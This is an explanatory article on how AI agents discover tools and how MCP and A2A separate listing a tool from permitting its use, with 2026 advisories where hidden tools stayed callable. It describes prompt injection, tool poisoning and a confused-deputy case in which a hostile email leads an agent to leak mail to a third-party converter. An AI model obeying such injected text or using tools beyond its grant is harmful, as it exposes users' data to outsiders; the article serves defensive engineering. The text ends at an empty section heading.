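# Tool discovery and tool permission in AI agents

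## What happens between an agent learning of a tool and using it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by having other software act for it. The model itself produces only text, so to search a mailbox or update a record it depends on tools, which are outside functions that the program can run at the model's request. The program gives the model a definition of each tool. The model responds with a structured request that names one of them, and the program runs the function and returns the result for the model to use in its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. The definition covers reading a file as well as deleting one, because both need somebody's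 permission.

Before Anthropic published *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* in November 2024, developers had to write custom code to connect each tool or data source to each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced this with one open standard for finding out which tools a program offers and calling them. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026.

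MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client manages the connection.

In discovery, a client learns from a server that a tool exists and how to call it. Authorization is the decision that a given caller may make a given call. It differs from authentication, which only establishes who the caller is. A mail company can know whose agent is calling and still have no grounds to let it send mail.

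### One request in five steps

For example, a user might connect an office agent to two servers. A trusted mail company runs one, which offers the tools read_mail and send_mail. The other is a currency converter from a third party the user knows little about. The only permission the user has granted the agent is to read mail. The user then asks what last month's hotel in Lisbon cost in dollars.

Before the agent can act on the hotel, each client must send its server a tools/list request, and the server must answer with a set of tool definitions. A definition gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments it accepts. It can also include a display title and hints about the tool's behaviour. Whoever runs the server writes all of this. The mail server lists both its tools because it can perform both. According to *Tools*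 (2026), the page of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers these messages, a server may shorten the list to fit the caller's permissions, but it does not have to.

In the second step, the host merges the definitions from all connected servers into a single registry that the model can read, according to the project's architecture overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host with many servers may withhold some definitions until a task requires them. The definitions it passes on enter the model's context, the text the model works from, along with the user's question. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that servers should not read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the separate clients keep the connections apart. However, the model reads the mail company's text and the converter's text together in its context.

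Third, the model proposes a call by outputting a tool's name and some arguments, here read_mail and a search for the hotel's invoice. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The host intercepts the proposal and can still drop it. Surapani and colleagues insist that the model's choice of a tool is an input to authorization and cannot replace it, because a model does not reliably identify which actions it is permitted to take.

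In the fourth step, a component permits or refuses the call. Engineers call this component an enforcement point if every call has to pass through it. It can be the host, a gateway between clients and servers, or the server itself. The host can check the user's settings or show a confirmation prompt. In a design that the OpenID Foundation (2026) has drafted for MCP, the gateway or the server submits the call to a separate decision service. The call for the hotel invoice is permitted because the user has granted mail reading.

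A system may also have no component that performs this step. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the American signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, criticizes many MCP implementations for leaving out authentication. Those that include it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, change or delete. The agency wrote this in May 2026, two months before the protocol's current version tightened its authorization rules, but a new specification does not repair servers already in use. If an office agent were built on such a server, nothing would enforce the difference between permission to read mail and permission to send it.

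Last, the server runs the function, which requires a credential that the mailbox will accept. This step uses someone's authority, and the credential determines whose. Suppose the mail server has an access token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets users give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions, and this one has a scope for reading but none for sending. The agent then acts with the user's authority, and the mailbox itself would reject an attempt to send.

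Suppose instead that the mail server logs in with one key that covers everything in the account. The user's read-only grant now exists only as a setting in the host or the gateway. If the host or gateway lets a send_mail call through, the mailbox will accept it. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who holds a static key like this can use it, so the receiving service can't tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. The NSA describes a similar real arrangement in the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Users gave the server blanket access to act for them, and its tools could end up with read and write access to both private and public repositories, with no narrower grant for a particular repository or operation.

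Even a well-scoped token limits an agent's actions only coarsely. If the user had granted a scope for sending mail, it would not specify to whom the agent may write, about what, or until when. Surapani and colleagues make this point about OAuth scopes in general. Checking the scope alone therefore leaves much of the fourth step undone.

The server returns the invoice, the host adds it to the model's context, and the model proposes a call to the converter with an amount in euros. The user never granted a standing permission for that tool, so a careful host shows the amount and asks for approval before making the call. The call uses no mailbox credential. If the converter needs a key for an exchange-rate source, its operator supplies one, and the user shares only the information in the call's arguments.

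### Listed is one question, permitted another

The first step determines which tools are listed, and the fourth determines which are permitted. Different parties may control these steps, so a tool can be only listed, only permitted, both, or neither.

| Position of the tool | Example in the office agent | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and permitted | read_mail, as in the hotel request | Checks the call and its arguments, then runs it |
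| Listed and refused | send_mail, which the mail server lists for every customer | Refuses the call however often the model proposes it; the host may ask the user for a wider grant |
| Unlisted and permitted | read_mail, in a host that holds back mail definitions until a task needs them | Runs the call if one arrives, since leaving out a definition to save space withdraws no permission |
| Unlisted and refused | send_mail, where the mail server drops it from the lists it sends to read-only users | Refuses the call because the user has not granted sending, exactly as it would if the tool were listed |

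The grant decides the outcome in every row. Removing send_mail from the list makes the model less likely to propose sending anything and spares the user some pointless refusals, but it does not block a send_mail call that arrives anyway.

An agent may still be able to call a tool that has been removed from its list. If a developer filters out send_mail, the model may stop using it because it is no longer told about the tool, but this doesn't remove the agent's ability to send mail. MCP has been stateless since its July 2026 version, meaning that a server handles each request on its own, and a tools/call request contains a name and arguments but no record of the list that the caller saw. Unless the server checks what the caller may do each time, it has no basis for refusing the call. The agent may still have the tool's name from an earlier conversation, a cached list or the server's public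 documentation.

The other tempting approach is to treat a listed tool as permitted, because the user connected the server and the server offers the tool. With the mail server, this lets the agent send mail, even though the company lists its whole product without knowing what this user wanted. With the converter, the consequence is worse, because its operator could grant itself new permissions. If the operator added a tool for reading files tomorrow, that tool would count as permitted just because the operator had listed it.

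### Why discovery at run time makes a difference

When developers chose an agent's tools, it was reasonable to treat every listed tool as permitted. A developer who builds an agent with six fixed functions has normally read their code, written their descriptions and decided which credentials they get. Listing a function meant that someone responsible for the product had approved it, and changing the list required a new release. Treating listed tools as permitted could still go wrong, because a user might not want to allow everything the developer had approved.

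With run-time discovery, the tool list has a different author and can change at any time. A server can notify subscribed clients when its tools change. In the Model Context Protocol's overview, the host then immediately refreshes its registry and updates what the model can use, even mid-conversation. This is convenient and works well when the server is honest, because new features are available immediately. No step requires a person to read the new definitions. Surapani and colleagues call the result tool-set drift. In their example, an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. They recommend requiring a fresh approval whenever a tool is added or its schema changes. The NSA reports that in practice a trusted server can often change what it does or which data it reaches without new approval, and that users often never find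 out.

The number of available tools adds to the difficulty. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions rather than fetch information. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in the directory for its Claude assistant that July. It also described a feature that lets an administrator authorize a server once, after which every employee in the relevant groups inherits the connection at first login. This saves a lot of tedious setup, but it also means that one early decision covers every tool list the server sends afterwards, unless the company also checks individual tools.

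### How a permitted call can serve the wrong person

So far the office agent has worked from the user's own request, but it also reads text written by other people. Three ideas from computer security, two of them decades older than language models, explain why that matters for permission.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Database engineers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model takes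 in everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the risk, but not remove it, by training a model to favour its user's instructions or by marking off untrusted passages. In the office agent, the hostile text might be in an email, in the converter's results or in the converter's description. Researchers call the last variant tool poisoning.

Ambient authority is permission that applies to whatever a program does, whoever prompted the action. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In Unix, their example, a program requests to open a file by naming it, without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account under which the program runs. Much as a Unix program names a file, a model making an MCP tool call supplies a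 tool name and arguments, while the token travels separately in the layer that carries messages between client and server. If the host attaches the mailbox token to every call bound for the mail server, a read_mail call prompted by a stranger's email gets the same token as one prompted by the user.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write in the system directory, where the company kept its billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The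 operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

Every check in that story was correct, since the compiler did have permission to write in the directory. But it held authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found them inadequate. Refusing all output to the system directory would have blocked users who had a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing to write to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. A new system call let the compiler choose explicitly between its two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy blamed a design in which one mechanism specified which file to write and an unrelated mechanism authorized the writing. He preferred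 capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorize access to it.

The office agent is a deputy of the same kind. The compiler misused its authority only when a customer supplied one particular sort of file name, and a programmer could hope to find every place where that might happen. But ordinary prose, in any wording, can lead a model to misuse its authority. David C calls such systems "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

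For the office agent, that advice rules out leaving the fourth step to the model's discretion. It also exposes a limit of checking tools one at a time. If hostile text leads the agent to read private mail and include some of it in a request to the converter, each step may have the user's permission. The user has granted mail reading, and may have approved the converter request without looking closely at its arguments. The converter's operator then has part of the mailbox's contents, which nobody authorized it to read, even though the agent has sent no email.

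## Does the protocol treat a listed tool as a permitted one?

The office agent cannot send mail against the user's wishes if some component checks on every call that the user has given permission. The wording of the MCP specification determines whether anyone has to build that component. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, does not make a listed tool a permitted one. It requires servers to control access, but it gives no method for deciding which caller may use which tool and leaves most of that decision to the people who build hosts and servers.

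The Model Context Protocol specification uses MUST for an absolute requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer needs a good reason to set aside, and MAY for a free choice. Its opening page, in the draft of the current revision, limits these meanings to words in capitals, so a lower-case "must" has only its everyday meaning.

### What the current text requires

Two pages hold most of the relevant rules. The *Tools* page covers listing and calling, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers access tokens. These are the rules that bear on the office agent:

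| Action | Who would do it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tools/list with the tools "currently available to the requesting client" | Server | MUST |
| Vary the list with the caller's credentials | Server | MAY |
| Vary the list with the connection | Server | MUST NOT |
| Support authorization at all | Client and server | OPTIONAL |
| Follow MCP's framework when supporting authorization over HTTP | Client and server | SHOULD |
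| Reject access tokens meant for another server | Server using the framework | MUST |
| Implement "proper access controls" | Server | MUST |
| Give a human the chance to refuse a call | Host | SHOULD |
| Refuse a call to a tool missing from the caller's list | Server | No specific rule |
| State in a tool's definition which scope a call needs | Server | No field for it |

The word "available" could mean that a tool is installed and working, or that this caller may use it. The rest of the paragraph in Model Context Protocol supports the first meaning. A server MAY adapt its list to the authorization sent with the request, for example by returning only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. If "available" meant "permitted", this would have to be a MUST, because a server that listed send_mail for a read-only user would be listing a tool unavailable to that user. Since it is a MAY, the mail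 company can list both of its tools for everyone and still comply.

A client can't tell whether a server has filtered its tool list, because the response to tools/list doesn't indicate this. A host developer who had tested only against filtering servers might treat every listed tool as permitted, which would work until a user connected a server that lists everything. A client also can't safely assume that a server will refuse calls to unlisted tools. The page defines an error for an unknown tool, but it doesn't require a server to return that error, or any other, when a caller asks for a tool that the server left off its list.

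The ban on varying the list by connection came with the move to a stateless protocol. A server also may not change the list as a side effect of earlier requests on the connection, so the mail server cannot wait to list send_mail until the agent has called another tool. The list may still vary by credentials because they are sent with each request. Credentials are now the only property of the caller that the page names as grounds for a different list. This links listing to authorization more closely than earlier revisions did, although servers are not required to vary the list by credentials.

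The requirement for "proper access controls" comes closest to calling for a permission check on each call. It appears in a short list of server duties, alongside validating inputs and limiting the rate of calls, and the page does not define "proper". The mail company might reasonably conclude that it has to check for permission to send on every send_mail call, but a company that checked only whether the caller had an account could also argue that it had complied. The rules on tokens are much more exact. For instance, when a client compares the name of the service that issued an authorization response with the name it expected, the two must match exactly, including any trailing slash.

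The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that a model can discover and invoke them automatically, based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. The term describes who selects a tool. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and says clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the arguments. A host that runs every call without asking goes against these recommendations but breaks no MUST. The developer of an agent that works overnight would have a reason to build such a host, since no one may be available to approve calls.

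The opening page appears stricter because hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but that "must" is in lower case. The sentence was in the first revision (Model Context Protocol, 2024), and the project has not made it a capitalized requirement since.

### Knowing the caller and permitting the call

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the authorization component as a framework for authentication and authorization on HTTP connections. It does both, but mostly at the level of the whole server.

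When the office agent first contacts the mail server without a token, the server rejects the request with status code 401. The response includes what the client needs to find the mail server's authorization server, which issues tokens. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves the access the client requested. The client then receives a token for the mail server and must attach it to every HTTP request. The mail server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this mail server.

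These steps establish whose agent is calling and that the user has let it use the mail server, but not whether it may call send_mail. Only the token's scopes bear on that, and the mail company defines them. It could create one scope for reading and another for sending, then reject a send_mail call that lacks the second with a 403, the code for insufficient permission. Or it could create a single scope for both tools, which satisfies every rule about tokens but gives the user no way to allow reading without sending.

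Since July, clients SHOULD also identify themselves on each request. An example call in the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes the client's name and version number. The client supplies these values itself, so the server can't use them to verify who is calling.

What a server advertises can still affect how much permission a client requests. A server SHOULD tell the client which scopes it needs, and if it doesn't, the client SHOULD ask for every scope that the server publishes as supported. The reason given in the November 2025 Model Context Protocol text was that general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose among its scopes, so the authorization server and the user should decide during consent. The July revision keeps the rule but omits the explanation. Under that revision, the published scopes are meant to be the minimum for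 basic functions, and the user still has to approve the request, so publishing a scope does not grant it. But if the mail company included its sending scope in the published list, a user who wanted the agent only to read mail would have to notice the extra item on the consent screen.

The framework does not cover servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages with the host through standard input and output (stdio). A stdio server SHOULD NOT follow the framework and instead takes credentials from its environment, typically from settings it receives at startup. If a local mail server holds one key to the whole account, the calls it receives carry no token or scopes that would let it distinguish a read-only agent from any other. The server must still implement access controls, since the *Tools* page makes no exception for local servers, but its author has to design them without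 help from the protocol.

Authorization is optional even for remote servers. The currency converter has little reason to make users sign in, because it holds nothing private. A developer whose server deletes files can also leave authorization out, but would then have to meet the access-control requirement another way.

### What each revision added

Anthropic counts the July release as the fifth version of the Model Context Protocol specification. Over those five versions, the project has added detailed rules about tokens, but the wording of the instruction to "implement proper access controls" has not changed since the November 2024 text.

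That first version had no authorization framework. Developers who needed to identify their server's callers had to choose their own method, and other people's clients might not support it.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists the first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1, in the March 2025 revision. The framework gave clients and servers a common way to obtain and present tokens. In the worked example in the accompanying authorization text, Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP server also acted as the authorization server, although a developer could separate the two. A mail company with an existing login service could send users there, but its MCP server then had to generate a second token and keep it linked to the one from the login service. The text mentioned scopes as a reason for a 403 error but gave no guidance on choosing them. It also did not explicitly require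 servers to check whether a token was meant for them.

In June 2025 the project took token issuing away from MCP servers. A dedicated authorization server now handles sign-in and issues the tokens, according to OAuth specialist Parecki (2025). Clients also had to name the server for which they wanted a token, a rule that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for June explains as a defence against malicious servers obtaining tokens. Without this rule, the converter's operator might obtain a token that the mail server would accept. The protection works only if the authorization server supports binding tokens to a recipient, according to the current security guidance (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

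The June authorization text, Model Context Protocol (2025), also forbade MCP servers to pass a client's token on to another service, and required them to use a separate token there. Otherwise, the other service might accept the client's token on the assumption that the MCP server had already validated it, and so become a confused deputy. These rules determine where a token is valid, but the server's developer still decided which tools it gave access to.

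The November 2025 revision made it more practical to separate permission to read from permission to send, provided that the server's author defined a scope for each. Its *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists incremental consent, which lets an agent start with permission to read and request more when a call requires it. The revision's page on tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025) still had no rule about which tools a list should contain.

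That rule was introduced in July 2026, but most of the authorization changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July protect how clients obtain tokens. If an authorization response names its issuer, the client must check that name against the one it recorded earlier before using the response to get a token. The client also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that clients registering automatically must now declare their application type, so the authorization server can apply different checks to web and native applications.

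*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the release as a decisive security hardening that turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. That description fits the token rules, which address clients and servers that send or accept tokens wrongly. But the new checks do not stop the office agent from acting as a confused deputy, because a call prompted by a hostile email carries a genuine token and passes all of them.

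Two security vendors made a similar criticism. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that the July changes strengthen client authentication but leave delegation, audit and the authorization of individual requests outside the specification. Permit.io's *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* distinguishes the access that OAuth delegates from the decision whether to run a particular call. Both companies have a commercial interest in finding a gap, but the specification largely supports their criticism. Tigera overstates it slightly, because a server must validate the token on every request and can reject a request whose token lacks the required scope. But the specification has no rule for deciding whether a token with the right scope is enough to authorize a particular message to a particular recipient.

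The draft *Tools* page on the Model Context Protocol site has the same wording as the July text on listing, human refusal and access controls, and adds no such rule.

### Two readings of the text

A critic could conclude that MCP treats a listed tool as a permitted one. The best evidence is the diagram of a tool call on the *Tools* page, in which the client fetches the list, the model selects a tool, and the client sends the call. The diagram includes notices that the list has changed, but no step in which anyone decides whether to allow the call. If a developer built exactly what it shows, the host would let the model call every listed tool.

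The rule on malformed tool definitions also supports the critic, but more weakly, because it concerns a technical fault rather than what a caller is entitled to do. A client using HTTP must reject a tool whose definition breaks certain formatting rules, and the page defines rejection as leaving the tool out of the list. In this case, the client does prevent a tool's use by leaving it out.

An Internet-Draft by Mohiuddin goes further and claims that the MCP specification has no normative security requirements. (Internet-Drafts are proposals with no official standing, and anyone may submit one to the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols.) The claim is wrong as stated, because servers using the authorization framework MUST reject tokens meant for others, all servers that offer tools MUST implement access controls, and clients MUST distrust a tool's behaviour annotations unless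 they come from a trusted server. It would be more accurate to say that the specification has no requirement about permission for individual tools that is precise enough to test.

Several passages suggest that the protocol does not treat a listed tool as a permitted one. It allows servers to filter lists by scope and separately requires them to control access, and both rules would make little sense if listing a tool already gave a caller the right to use it. In non-binding guidance on the handles that servers use to keep track of state, the *Tools* page states that "a handle is a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's authorization each time. The same reasoning applies to a tool's name, although the page does not say so.

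On the other reading, the protocol's designers deliberately left permission to hosts and servers. The architecture page, Model Context Protocol (2026), makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements and for handling the user's authorization decisions. The opening page states that MCP "cannot enforce" its principles of consent and tool safety at the protocol level, and recommends that implementers build consent and authorization flows into their applications. The authorization page likewise leaves the internal workings of the authorization server out of scope. A charter for one of the project's interest groups, published by Model Context Protocol, treats authentication similarly, leaving each host to decide how to identify its own users.

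This division is practical partly because the same protocol has to serve a bank and a weather service, and no single set of permissions would suit both. The mail company knows which of its functions send mail, while the host has better access to the user's request, which was only for a hotel invoice. Leaving the whole decision to either one would discard information that the other has.

This arrangement gives two parties the same job without saying which part each must do. The mail company might rely on the host to ask the user before sending anything, since the specification recommends confirmation for sensitive operations. The host's developer might skip the confirmation, assuming that the server lists only the tools the token permits, since the specification allows that. The server would still stop an unwanted send_mail call if the mail company had defined a separate scope for sending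 and checked it. If a single scope covered the whole mailbox, or a local server held one key, the mail would go out.

The protocol's text is therefore better read as deliberately delegating permission decisions than as confusing a listed tool with a permitted one. However, a developer could build a system that treats the two as the same without clearly breaking a rule.

### Skills in the Agent2Agent protocol

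The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and later transferred to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to other agents. Its nearest equivalent to a tool list is the agent card, a structured file that gives an agent's address, its skills and the authentication methods it accepts. Each skill has a name and a description, often with sample requests. The calling agent sends a message about what it wants, and the receiving agent works out how to respond, whereas an MCP tool is called by name. If the mail company offered a mail agent in place of its two tools, the card might list finding messages and sending messages as skills, and the office agent would ask the mail agent for the Lisbon invoice in a message.

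An agent card can list the credentials an agent requires in general and add requirements for a single skill. An MCP tool definition has no field for per-tool requirements. An agent can also show a fuller card to authenticated callers. The A2A specification leaves the decision about each request to the receiving agent's operator, who may tie skills to OAuth scopes. Listing a skill therefore doesn't give callers permission to use it, just as listing a tool doesn't in MCP. Enforcement may be harder in A2A, however. An MCP server receives the name send_mail and can check whether the caller's scopes cover it, but a mail agent in A2A receives a request in prose and has to work out whether it involves sending mail before applying any rule about sending.

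## What goes wrong when hiding a tool is the only protection?

The MCP specification has no specific rule requiring a server to refuse calls to tools it leaves off a caller's list, and some servers have accepted such calls. Between May and July 2026, advisories appeared for four MCP products whose developers had restricted a list, a registry or one route into the product but left other calls unchecked. In the clearest case, a server for managing Kubernetes had a setting that controlled which tools clients saw but not which ones they could run.

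### A read-only mode for Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. Administrators usually control it with a command-line program called kubectl, and the open-source project mcp-server-kubernetes offers kubectl's commands as MCP tools. An agent can use them to find out why an application crashed or to delete the application. Pignati (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-46519*, a post for the security vendor NeuralTrust, that the project had more than 20,000 downloads a week.

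Operators of the Kubernetes MCP server could limit the agent with three settings. One allowed only read-only tools, another excluded destructive tools, and the third allowed only the tools an operator listed by name. The project documented all three as access controls, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The project's introduction, reproduced on Archestra's catalogue page *MCP Server for kubernetes management commands*, said the non-destructive mode "disables all destructive operations". Its diagram placed the filter between an incoming tool request and the code that carries out kubectl operations. An operator who read this introduction had good reason to think every call went through the filter.

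Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes*, a security company's copy of the full advisory, traces the fault to two functions in the same file. The function that answered tools/list requests applied the operator's settings, but the function that handled calls looked up the tool by name and ran it without checking them. Any client that knew a tool's name could therefore use it, and the project published the names in its documentation.

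Pignati reports that under the read-only setting, a client received a list of eight tools. The server had at least 22, the number listed in both Anthropic's directory page *Kubernetes MCP Server* and PolicyLayer's *Kubernetes Tools*, a catalogue that sorts them by risk. The call function imposed no condition, so the client could still call all 22, including at least 14 it could not see. One of the 22, kubectl_generic, runs any kubectl command, so a client that knew only that tool's name could do almost anything the others could.

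Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found the fault and confirmed it on a live cluster under each of the three settings. Each time, the deletion tool was missing from the list but still worked. Operators could require an access token, but this only controlled who could reach the server, and any client that presented the token could call every tool.

The possible damage depended on the permissions of the service account, the identity the server uses in the cluster. Corgea notes that development and staging systems commonly run the server with full administrator rights, which effectively gave anyone who could reach it control of the cluster. But Pignati points out that the fault could not give the server more authority than Kubernetes had already granted it. If an operator had given the account read-only permission, the cluster itself would have rejected a request to delete something.

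Even as it was, the filter made accidents less likely for one person running the server on a laptop, because a model mostly chooses from the tools it has been shown. That person could also have run kubectl directly, so the filter didn't need to block them. But the project also supported shared installations that many clients reached over HTTP, where operators relied on the settings to keep different users or roles apart. Those clients belonged to other people, and nothing required them to call only the listed tools.

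Version 3.6.0 fixed the fault by applying the same filter at the start of the call function, which now returns an error for any tool outside the allowed set. The vulnerability scores 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a "high" rating. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), includes an 11 June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which noted a published proof of concept but did not classify the vulnerability as actively exploited. The OSV entry lists every earlier release as affected and the change that introduced the fault as unknown, so operators can't tell from it how long the settings had been failing.

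### Other routes to a restricted tool

Obot is a platform that gives an organization's staff access to MCP servers through a gateway. Administrators write rules that reserve a server for particular groups. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026), an entry in GitLab's advisory database, the gateway did not apply those rules when a user connected, so anyone with an Obot login and a server's identifier could connect to that server and call its tools. The gateway, a natural place to enforce the rules, instead accepted the identifier as if it were a permission, a mistake that the MCP specification warns against in its advice on state handles.

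The mcp-memory-service software, which stores information for AI applications to look up later, did check a permission on every request, but it was the wrong one for some tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026) explains that the MCP endpoint required only the OAuth scope for reading, then passed tool calls straight to functions that included writing and deleting. The product's older web interface required the scope for writing. A client with a read-only token could therefore change stored memories through MCP but not through the web interface. The token was genuine and meant for this server, so it would have passed the checks that the MCP specification sets out in most detail.

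Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, went further than the protocol by letting developers name the scopes that each tool requires. Its code for the November 2025 version of MCP checked those scopes, but OSV's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) records that its code for three earlier versions did not. Clients could choose the MCP version, so a client with a low-privilege token could use one of the earlier versions to reach an administrator's tool. Upgrading the Toolbox to version 1.4.0 fixes this, according to *CVE-2026-11719*, a page by the security vendor Kodem.

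Six weeks later, Google published a second vulnerability in the same product. Lutra Security's *Authorization Bypass in MCP Toolbox Legacy HTTP Endpoints* (2026), a copy of Google's record, describes a flaw in an older HTTP interface that operators can switch on. Callers who had not logged in could use the interface to run tools that the scope setting was supposed to protect. The flaw affects versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0, so it was still present in the release that fixed the older protocol versions.

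| Product and advisory | Restriction the operator expected | Missing check | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-server-kubernetes, CVE-2026-46519 | Clients can use only the tools that the settings allow | The call function ignored the settings | 8.8, high (CVSS 3.1) | Version 3.6.0 |
| Obot, GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp | Only chosen groups can use a server | The gateway did not apply the group rules to connections | 9.6, critical (CVSS 3.1) | Version 0.21.1 |
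| mcp-memory-service, CVE-2026-49291 | A read-only token cannot change anything | The MCP endpoint never required the write scope | 8.1, high (CVSS 3.1) | Version 10.65.3 |
| MCP Toolbox, CVE-2026-11719 | Callers need the scopes named for each tool | Code for three older protocol versions skipped the scope check | 8.6, high (CVSS 4.0) | Version 1.4.0 |
| MCP Toolbox, CVE-2026-14537 | Callers need the scopes named for each tool | The older HTTP interface skipped the scope check | 8.1, high (CVSS 4.0) | Google's record lists only 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 as affected |

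The scores do not rank the products reliably, because they come from two versions of the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the last vulnerability 8.1 on the newer version and 9.8, or critical, on the older one. The scores also depend on the kind of harm possible. Obot's score is high partly because the formula adds weight for damage beyond the faulty component, here to the servers behind the gateway. The score for mcp-memory-service includes nothing for leaked information, because a client with a read-only token could already read the memories.

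### Why the gap is easy to leave

In each product, developers restricted one way of reaching a function but left the function itself open to callers who used another. The Kubernetes project applied the restriction to the tool list. Google put the check in its newest protocol code, so each older route needed its own copy. Developers can easily miss this omission in MCP because listing and calling are separate requests, which most servers handle in separate functions. Now that MCP is stateless, a server also has to work out again on each call what the caller may do.

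Ordinary use does not reveal the fault either. If a developer turns on the read-only setting and asks an agent to delete something, the model will probably find no deletion tool in its list and reply that it can't, so the restriction seems to work. A server that checked every call would produce the same result, because in both cases nobody has tried the forbidden call.

Web developers were making this mistake long before language models existed. A site hides the administrators' menu from ordinary users, but its server carries out administrators' requests from anyone. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security faults, calls this broken function level authorization. The Kubernetes, Google and mcp-memory-service cases fit this category closely. The Obot case is closer to a related OWASP category, broken object level authorization, in which a user supplies the identifier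 of something that belongs to other people and the server returns it without checking that the user is allowed to see it.

On the web, the fix is for the server to check permission whenever a function is called, regardless of what the page displayed, and the same fix works for tool servers. But an agent is more likely than a website visitor to call something hidden by accident. A visitor mostly clicks on what the page offers and has to go out of their way to send any other request. A model writes out a tool's name every time it proposes a call, and it may have read that name in documentation. Some hosts may drop proposed calls to tools they haven't listed, but the operator of a shared server doesn't choose its clients' hosts and can't rely on this. Corgea counts a misconfigured agent, as well as an attacker, among those who could have triggered the Kubernetes fault.

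### What a regression test must establish

Developers rerun regression tests with every release to catch repaired faults that return. For these vulnerabilities, the test must show that a caller without permission for a tool cannot run it by any route the product supports. A test that only inspected the tool list would have passed on every faulty release of the Kubernetes server.

The test has to try every tool in the server's code, because the list the server returns leaves out the hidden ones. For the Kubernetes server's read-only setting, that means at least 22 calls, of which eight should succeed and the rest fail. Checking the successes prevents a server that refuses every call from passing.

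A test of whether the server refuses a forbidden call should use a call that is valid in every other respect, since a server might reject a badly formed one for reasons unrelated to permission. The test should then check the cluster or database itself to confirm that nothing has changed, because the server could return an error after the deletion has already happened.

The rest of the test follows from the other advisories. For Google's product, it would have to repeat the same attempts for each of four protocol versions and for the older HTTP interface. For mcp-memory-service, it would have to use a read-only token to try every tool that writes or deletes. For Obot, it would need a user from outside the permitted group who has the server's correct identifier. Developers keep adding tools and may forget to classify them, so the test should also check that restricted callers can't use a dummy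 tool that no rule mentions.

Testing a large product this way can take several hundred calls, which a computer can make in minutes. But somebody has to remember every route, and a team that forgot to check permission on an old interface may well forget to test it too. This is one argument for having all routes pass through a single check.

Even a complete test of this kind would not reveal a mistake in the operator's list of allowed tools. Glama's *mcp-server-kubernetes*, another directory page, shows 18 tools. It shows none of the six that the project's documentation says the non-destructive mode disables, which is consistent with a server running in that mode. The 18 include exec_in_pod, which runs a command the caller chooses inside a running application. Some commands delete data, so an agent could destroy something even if the server enforced this list perfectly. The documentation's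 sample configuration also labels the non-destructive mode "kubernetes-readonly", although the mode allows creating and changing resources. An operator who relied on the label would expect a much tighter restriction than the project intended.

### Checks that run but misread the request

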